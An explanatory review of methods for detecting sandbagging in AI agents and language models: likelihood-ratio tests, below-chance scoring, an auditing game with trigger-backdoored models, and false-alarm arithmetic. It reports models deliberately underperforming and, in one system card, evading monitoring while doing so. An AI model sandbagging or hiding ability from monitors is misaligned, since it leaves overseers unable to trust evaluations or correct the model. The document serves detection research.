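Dyer and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test to detect this behaviour. It compares the probability of a record of scores if the agent follows the best sandbagging strategy with its probability if the agent is incompetent and always takes the weakest action. If the sandbagger would start with the most dangerous action, a first score of 90 has a probability of 75% under sandbagging and 1% under incompetence, so it favours sandbagging by 75 to 1. If the sandbagger would start with the weakest action, both probabilities are 1% and the score provides no evidence.

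The test distinguished the two kinds of agent almost perfectly when the safety limit was 500 points, but it was almost useless at the strictest limit of 100, even when the unsupervised period was fairly short. The weakest action earns an average of 120 points over 50 tests, so a limit of 100 leaves a sandbagger little room to behave differently from an incompetent agent.

The test also requires the evaluator to know how each action affects the scores and exactly how a sandbagger would behave. It compares only two explanations, so it doesn't account for an agent of middling ability or one that has misunderstood the task. The experiments used simulated decision-makers, not language models.

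### Errors that require knowing the answer

Clinicians face a similar problem with patients who may be faking an impairment. One method is to ask questions with two possible answers, so that a patient who doesn't know the answers should get about half of them right. Someone who gets only 20 out of 100 right almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. Even people who are faking rarely score that low, so clinicians combine several tests.

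*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for below-chance accuracy in three small language models. Instructed to underperform deliberately, each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. All 12 combinations of model and subject scored above the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini largely did not follow the instruction to do badly, and gave the same answer as before to 61–89% of questions. Llama-3-8B changed its answers, but mostly by shifting towards options E and F, regardless of which option was right. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points with the instruction.

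The missing signature appeared when Cacioli instead asked the models for the least likely answer. Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%, and Phi's fell to 3.0% in two subjects. These models could avoid right answers, but the instruction to underperform didn't make them do it.

A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), moved the answers to different letters. Llama still chose E about half the time, but it kept the same letter on only 37.3% of individual questions, below the 50% criterion the study had set in advance. The preference for certain letters is therefore clear only across many questions. Nobody knows how often other demanding prompts would produce the same pattern in an honest model.

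Larger models can show the clinical signature of scoring below chance. When Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20% of its ability and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 30%, both scored 1.2% on four-option questions. A model that ignored the questions would be expected to score at least about 24%, so these models must have used their knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. However, they were following an explicit request, and Gan and colleagues stress that such a score doesn't prove intent.

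This argument is weaker for probing. Suppose each of 20 tasks offers four probes, only one of them informative. An agent that chose at random would have just a 0.3% chance of missing the informative probe in every task. But an honest agent with a wrong idea of what matters doesn't choose at random. If it prefers short files and the useful information is always in a long one, it will miss the informative probe in all 20 tasks.

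### An audit with known sandbaggers

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection methods on models whose true abilities they knew. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless their input contained a hidden trigger. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises that required tools. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, though Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages.

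A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, without knowing how the first team had made the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It caught Oak, missed Cedar and suspected all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, Cedar as a sandbagger and Maple as honest, but it no longer identified Oak.

| Method | What it detected | Main problem |
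|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Some suspicious behaviour in Oak | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and misjudged honest models |
| Prompting for better performance | An 8-point gain for Oak on its hacking exercises | Honest models sometimes improved as much |
| Measuring signs of deception in the model's internal activity | Raised scores for Cedar on many tasks | Harmless habits such as double negatives also raised the scores |
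| Training on one correct example | Large gains for Cedar, and for Oak in a test after the game | Some honest models improved by 10 points or more |

The most relevant case for judging an agent by its probes is Yew, an honest model made by padding a copy of a small Llama model to look larger. The investigators expected more from a model of its apparent size, so they became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. They put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%. Yet small models with no reason to hold back often repeat themselves, as Qwen3-8B did on CodeGym.

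Oak was holding back, often by making tool calls that failed. But the investigators also had an honest reference model that sometimes failed in similar ways, so Oak's failed calls raised their suspicion only moderately.

Training on a correct example was the most successful method, but it measures hidden ability better than it detects sandbagging. It raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the hidden trigger raised it by only 13, so a large improvement can include new learning as well as recovered ability.

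All the tasks in the audit had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues note that sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work such as research, where nobody may be able to supply a correct example. They tested only ten models, five of them in an easier trial game, and had a single team of investigators, so they could not estimate detection rates. Their sandbagging models also may not have intended to underperform, since training had tied their performance directly to a trigger.

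Asking the model whether it is holding back is unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered yes to 6 of 11 questions about whether it had traits linked to sandbagging, and Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered yes to 3. Three other ordinary models made no such mistakes.

Reading a model's written reasoning has limits too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety tasks it dislikes, though his concern doesn't establish how often that happens.

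### Information gain as a detector

There appears to be no published test of expected information gain (EIG) or VOI as a sandbagging detector. The closest work is *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which is about whether models can learn to explore less during reinforcement learning. It uses a language model as a judge, and one of the warning signs in the judge's instructions is a tool call that looks reasonable but doesn't help narrow down the answer. The judge assesses informativeness without calculating information gain.

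A low EIG would be hard to interpret. Suppose a sandbagging agent already knows that the bug is in module 3. If EIG is calculated from the agent's beliefs, every probe about the bug's location has an EIG of zero, even the best ones. If it is calculated from the evaluator's beliefs, a useless test has an EIG of zero whether the agent chose it through incompetence or on purpose. The agent could also run informative tests and then submit a wrong answer, and its EIG would look normal.

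### How many flags would be right?

If sandbagging is rare, most of the runs that even a fairly accurate test flags would be honest. Suppose agents sandbag in 1% of 10,000 runs, and a test flags 80% of those runs and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 80 sandbagged runs and 495 honest ones.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 100 | 80 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

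Only 80 of the 575 flags, or about 14%, are correct. This share depends heavily on the rate of sandbagging, which is unknown. If agents sandbagged in 10% of runs, 64% of the flags would be correct, but if they did so in 0.1% of runs, fewer than 2% would be.

A second test helps most if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy and independent errors, it would flag 64 of the 80 sandbagging runs again but only about 25 of the 495 honest ones, so about 72% of the runs flagged twice would be sandbagging. But if half of the honest runs that failed the first test also failed the second, the figure would be only 21%. Two tests that both look for repeated commands would have this problem, because a weak agent like Yew would fail both. Changing the consequences of a high score would be a better second test.

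If 1% of runs involve sandbagging and a test catches 80% of them, it can flag at most about 0.09% of honest runs for 90% of its flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is that low, an evaluator would need about 3,300 independent honest runs with no false alarms. The two auditing games included six honest models.

A flag can therefore justify a closer look at the trajectory, a rerun or a second kind of test, but not a verdict on intent. In a safety evaluation, a flag is also a reason not to be reassured by the low score. If a correct example is available, the evaluator can train the model on it and measure again, as Taylor and colleagues recommend. This can reveal ability that the first score missed, whether or not the model was deliberately holding back.
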